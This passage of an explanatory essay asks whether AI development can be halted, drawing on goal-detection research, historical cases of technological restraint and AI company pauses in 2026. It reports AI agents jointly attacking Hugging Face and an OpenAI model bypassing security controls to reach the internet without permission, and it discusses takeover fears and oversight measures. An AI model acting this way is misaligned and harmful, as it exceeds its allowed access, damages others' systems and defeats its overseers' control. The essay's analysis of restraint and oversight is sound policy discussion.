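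Arghal and colleagues also trained separate programs to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. These programs placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but captured the walls less well. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's errors may therefore have been sensible moves based on a poor map, which behaviour alone couldn't have shown.

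However, the reconstructed map predicted the model's moves slightly worse overall than the real grid did. When the researchers altered the activity from which they had read the map, one layer at a time, the model's moves didn't change, so they haven't shown that the model used this map to choose its moves. The results make it reasonable to say that a language model pursues a goal during a short task. They are not evidence about longer-lasting goals or the much more capable models that companies were selling by late 2026.

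### One agent or a group

The tests are least reliable when many AI systems work together. When Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a person and a robot assistant who want the same outcome, it wrongly treated the two as one agent. They hope to correct this, but for now the method can't distinguish several agents with a common goal from one agent that acts in several places.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face the month before. The goal may have belonged to each agent separately, or to a group they formed by exchanging messages.

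Agents that come from the same model and have similar tasks could easily arrive at the same goal independently. By List and Pettit's standard, the group would itself be an agent only if it also had a way to reach common judgments and its members acted on these even when they would have decided differently alone. The difference matters for preventing another attack. If each agent has the goal, the developer has to change how it trains them. If the goal arises only when they communicate, it may be enough to stop them from communicating, and testing them one at a time could miss the danger.

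## Whether anyone can stop a technology

A developer that finds a dangerous goal in its AI agents can change how it trains them or switch them off. But its competitors may keep building similar agents, and people who disagree about out-of-control technology also disagree about whether anyone could stop those competitors. Ellul thought nobody could halt technical progress as a whole, whereas Noble described managers who rejected machines that worked. Stopping people from inventing a technology is probably harder than stopping them from using it, and delaying it may be easier than either.

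### Simultaneous invention

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. For example, four people in four countries discovered sunspots in 1611, according to a passage Kelly quotes on The Technium. At least six people claimed to have been the first to run a railway on electricity. In another passage Kelly (2010) quotes, Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

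Such lists show that simultaneous invention happens but not how often. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that cover all the ideas in a field. A 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists implies that someone else made the discovery first in about 2.5 per cent of research projects. A study of protein structures found a rate of 2.9 per cent. The rate for American patents was only 0.02 per cent, based on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first and about 6.3 million patents.

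Clancy used these rates to estimate how long the world would wait if an inventor gave up. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone else will publish the idea, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. Many more people work on problems that look important, so the yearly chance for those is higher. If it is 10 per cent, the chance of a twenty-year wait falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Clancy concluded that the main lines of science and technology would survive the loss of particular inventors, but many of the smaller offshoots would not.

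This is good evidence against trying to prevent an important invention by persuading one person to drop it. It is weaker evidence about what a government could do. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Governments and investors strongly influence where that attention goes. During the Cold War, American mathematicians gave some kinds of problem less attention than Soviet ones did, and the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a question for twenty years before a Soviet colleague could help him. Kelly concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving inevitability convincingly would require running history more than once.

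### The argument that the future is already written

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, made a much stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argued that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed roughly which technologies people will develop and in what order. They compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the stream but not stop it.

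They applied this to AI with an example about cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without human workers. They expected firms that replace workers to outcompete firms that give workers better tools. So they thought a developer's only choice was whether to hasten full automation or leave it to others.

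The essay ends with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. A company that sells automation benefits if people believe automation can't be stopped. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. In a rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute objected that the founders use inevitability to excuse themselves for speeding up harmful technologies.

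They list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but as far as archaeologists know, nobody there built carts, probably because there were no large animals to pull them. Societies in similar circumstances may converge without all following a single order of development.

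Barnett and colleagues also discuss two apparent counterexamples. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They propose nuclear weapons as a fairer test, because nothing else is as powerful. But the results are mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, but the United States and the Soviet Union never came close to giving up theirs.

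Kelly claims on The Technium that societies almost never give up a working technology without replacing it with something better. This claim is easier to defend than the image of the stream because it allows a society to drop a technology if it has a substitute. Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. A delay might be enough for anyone who thinks a few more years of safety research could prevent a disaster.

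### Technologies that people restricted or gave up

Restraint has worked best with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they soon agreed to phase them out completely.

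A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the replacements too. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country gained little by refusing to join. From 1990, richer members also helped poorer ones pay to switch. When scientists detected unexpected emissions of one banned CFC in 2018, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again within a few years.

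Substitutes for CFCs in refrigerators were mostly not ready when governments decided to act, so the availability of substitutes cannot be the only reason they did. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when regulation seemed likely again. The decision to restrict CFCs therefore helped to produce the substitutes that kept the cost of the restriction low.

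Human reproductive cloning became a practical question when Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. The following January, nineteen European countries signed a ban on cloning people, and others passed laws of their own. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human since. The procedure is still risky, and most people who can't conceive have better options, such as in vitro fertilisation. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that this case is weak evidence about technologies with large and quick rewards. But scientists will break such a taboo even for a doubtful benefit, as He Jiankui did in China, where he announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

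Supersonic airliners had strong backing from rival governments. President Kennedy launched an American programme in 1963, partly in response to the Anglo-French Concorde, but Congress stopped funding it in 1971 after complaints about its cost, noise and effect on the atmosphere. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and always cost far more per seat than a slower jet. The United States lost little by dropping out, because supersonic airliners turned out to have little commercial value. They may yet return. An American company, Boom, flew a supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, and President Trump ordered regulators that June to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land.

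Noel Perrin described the best-known older case in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gun-making, and samurai went back to the sword. Perrin took this as proof that a society can choose to reverse a technology. Kelly accepts the story and contrasts it with England, where Henry VIII couldn't enforce a ban on guns for anyone earning less than £100 a year.

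Historians have since doubted that Japan gave up the gun at all. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), showed that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against wild boar and other pests. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. But war largely disappeared, and with it the reason to make better guns, as Dafoe's account would suggest.

| Case | Was there an adequate substitute? | How strong was rivalry? |
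|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Yes, once companies had a reason to develop it | Commercial, and the treaty bound nearly all producers |
| **Human reproductive cloning** | Yes, for most people who want children | Weak |
| **Supersonic airliners** | Yes, slower and cheaper jets | Strong at first, then weak once the costs were clear |
| **Guns in Japan** | Swords were enough in peacetime | Weak for two centuries |
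| **Nuclear weapons, in the countries without them** | Partly, if a nuclear-armed ally offers protection | Often strong |

In the first four cases, people had a substitute, and either they had little to fear from rivals or a treaty protected them. Nuclear weapons are the case most relevant to AI, because many of the countries without them have dangerous rivals. Treaties and alliances have kept the number of nuclear-armed states small but have not persuaded the strongest ones to disarm.

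AI looks harder to give up than CFCs were if Barnett and colleagues are right that nothing else can do what fully autonomous systems will do. The Cosmos Institute hopes for powerful AI that leaves people in charge, a substitute it calls the AI equivalent of renewable energy. The history of refrigerators shows that the substitute doesn't have to exist yet, but firms would need a reason to look for it.

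### What the AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic has long justified its existence partly on the grounds that powerful AI is inevitable. Lawfare quotes the company's description of its founding bet, that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", developers who care about safety had better be among the leaders. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still writing that others would go ahead whatever Anthropic did, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained about in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. The following month Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

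In July, staff at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter supporting slower development to allow time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". A commentator in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* found this a little vague and asked for more specifics, such as experienced outside auditors and better ways to see what a model is doing internally.

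The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents took place the same month, and OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release, and a longer wait before its largest planned run. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement.

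On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and speed limits, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

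*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the replies from OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk didn't amount to full support for the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold the results from the public.

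Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models because one of them had bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed training its own next model until at least January. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

### A developer can stop its own work

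These events show that a company can stop some of its own work, at least for weeks. OpenAI did so at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than a hundred other employees.

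None of the pauses was complete. Anthropic carried on with smaller experiments, which Amodei admitted would make up for part of the delay. Each company decided for itself when conditions were good enough to resume. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises they have not yet had to keep. OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

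Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If the company produces a better model every 100 days, the rule lengthens each round by at most 14 per cent. If AI systems could do all the research in 14 days, the rule would double the length of a round, and however fast they worked, there could be no more than 26 rounds a year. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a more detailed Chinese version of the article. He would like a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow only four to six rounds a year. But a company could keep using its previous model during the wait, so the rule would do little if that model were nearly as good.

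### One developer can't stop the others

A single company can delay the most advanced AI by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose the leader is four weeks ahead and pauses for six. If the rival continues at the same speed, the next advance comes four weeks late, and the rival gets there two weeks before the leader. A pause by a company in second place doesn't delay the next advance at all. Anthropic's February policy makes commercial sense for this reason, but the policy also means the company has the least reason to pause when the race is closest.

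Events so far fit this reasoning. OpenAI paused in September, but Anthropic still planned to start training its next major model in November. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

A company can still influence its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says other companies then take much more interest in those practices. This is his own account, but soon after Amodei's first essay, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators. A company gives up far less by adopting a practice of this kind than by pausing for a long time, so the spread of such practices isn't strong evidence that pauses would spread too.

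*Coordinated pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities should pause, and that other developers should then pause related work until the danger had been dealt with. Nothing so automatic happened in 2026. One obstacle is competition law, because rivals who agree to slow down together may be forming a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

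Whether an agreement could hold depends partly on what the companies want. In the adoption game, each of the two trading firms did better by buying the faster link whatever the other did. But suppose two AI developers both fear a disaster. Each gets a payoff of 10 if both wait and 5 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each then prefers to wait if it expects the other to wait. If p is the probability that the other waits, the expected payoff is 10p + 2(1 − p) from waiting and 8p + 5(1 − p) from rushing, so waiting is better when p is above 0.6.

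In a game like this, a belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. A developer who thinks that others will rush anyway has good reason to rush, which gives the others a reason too. Outside evaluators could help by replacing developers' guesses about their rivals with reports from inside the rivals' offices. The executives' public statements suggest that they may see the situation this way, but such statements are easy to make, and a single important developer with different preferences is enough to spoil the agreement.

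### States have not tried to stop the field

In the debate over Critch's Production Web, Carl Shulman argued that a handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown. No group of governments attempted this in 2026. UA.News describes Trump as sceptical about slowing down, and the Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. But his administration planned to vet the most advanced models before release, and it brokered a voluntary accord between the large companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

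The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks. Amodei welcomed the agreement in his second essay. The channel would let either government warn the other about an accident, but it wouldn't require either of them to slow down.

Amodei's proposals also show how difficult a wider agreement would be. He calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports to it. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a joint slowdown would preserve an American lead.

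Within the United States, he asks Congress for a law to limit the speed of the most advanced work, and he prefers rules that forbid companies from training or using models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to UA.News, they don't explain what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down at all.

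A treaty on AI would need some of the features that made the Montreal Protocol work, especially a way to detect violations and penalties for countries that don't join. Training the largest models takes huge data centres and scarce chips, which are easier to detect than smuggled software. Finished models are much harder to contain, because anyone who obtains the files can copy them. States might therefore be able to limit the largest training runs even if they could do little about models that already exist.

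### How three theories read the record

| | A follower of Ellul | A constructivist | An economist of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A developer can stop its own work** | Only to improve its methods before carrying on | Yes. Executives decided to pause, and employees had asked for a slower pace | Yes, while the pause costs less than it is worth to the company |
| **A developer can stop the field** | No. Someone else will take the next step | Not alone, but it can change what others find acceptable | No, except for as long as its lead lasts |
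| **States together can stop the field** | Very unlikely, since they want the power AI gives them | Yes, if enough people organise to demand it | Yes, if they can detect cheating and make it unprofitable |

The pauses fit the Ellulian reading better than one might expect. The companies stopped to build better monitoring and safeguards, and Ellul thought that people correct one technique with another. Even OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence depends on a technical measure, perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. But the limit is meant to keep people in control, even if a more capable system would work perfectly. If companies kept to it, they would be refusing a more efficient technique for a reason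 that Ellul thought no longer counted.

Constructivists would look at who benefits from each story, as Vaccari did with Kurzweil's predictions. jodi7768 makes a similar complaint about AI in *The inevitability fetish*, quoting the remark that "All assertions of inevitability have agendas". The same suspicion can apply to calls for restraint. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti of Semafor thinks a slowdown would suit the leading companies because each new model costs more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced its delay, though other good news for the company came out that day.

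The economist's account best explains why the pauses were short and why both companies asked for common rules. It explains less well why Anthropic acted in November without waiting for those rules, unless the company expected acting early to bring it customers, recruits or a better law. A longer pause would be a better test. If a company with a close rival held back a profitable model for a year, the economist would have to give more weight to its leaders' convictions. The constructivist's account would be harder to defend if the United States and China agreed on limits they could verify and companies still found ways to exceed them.
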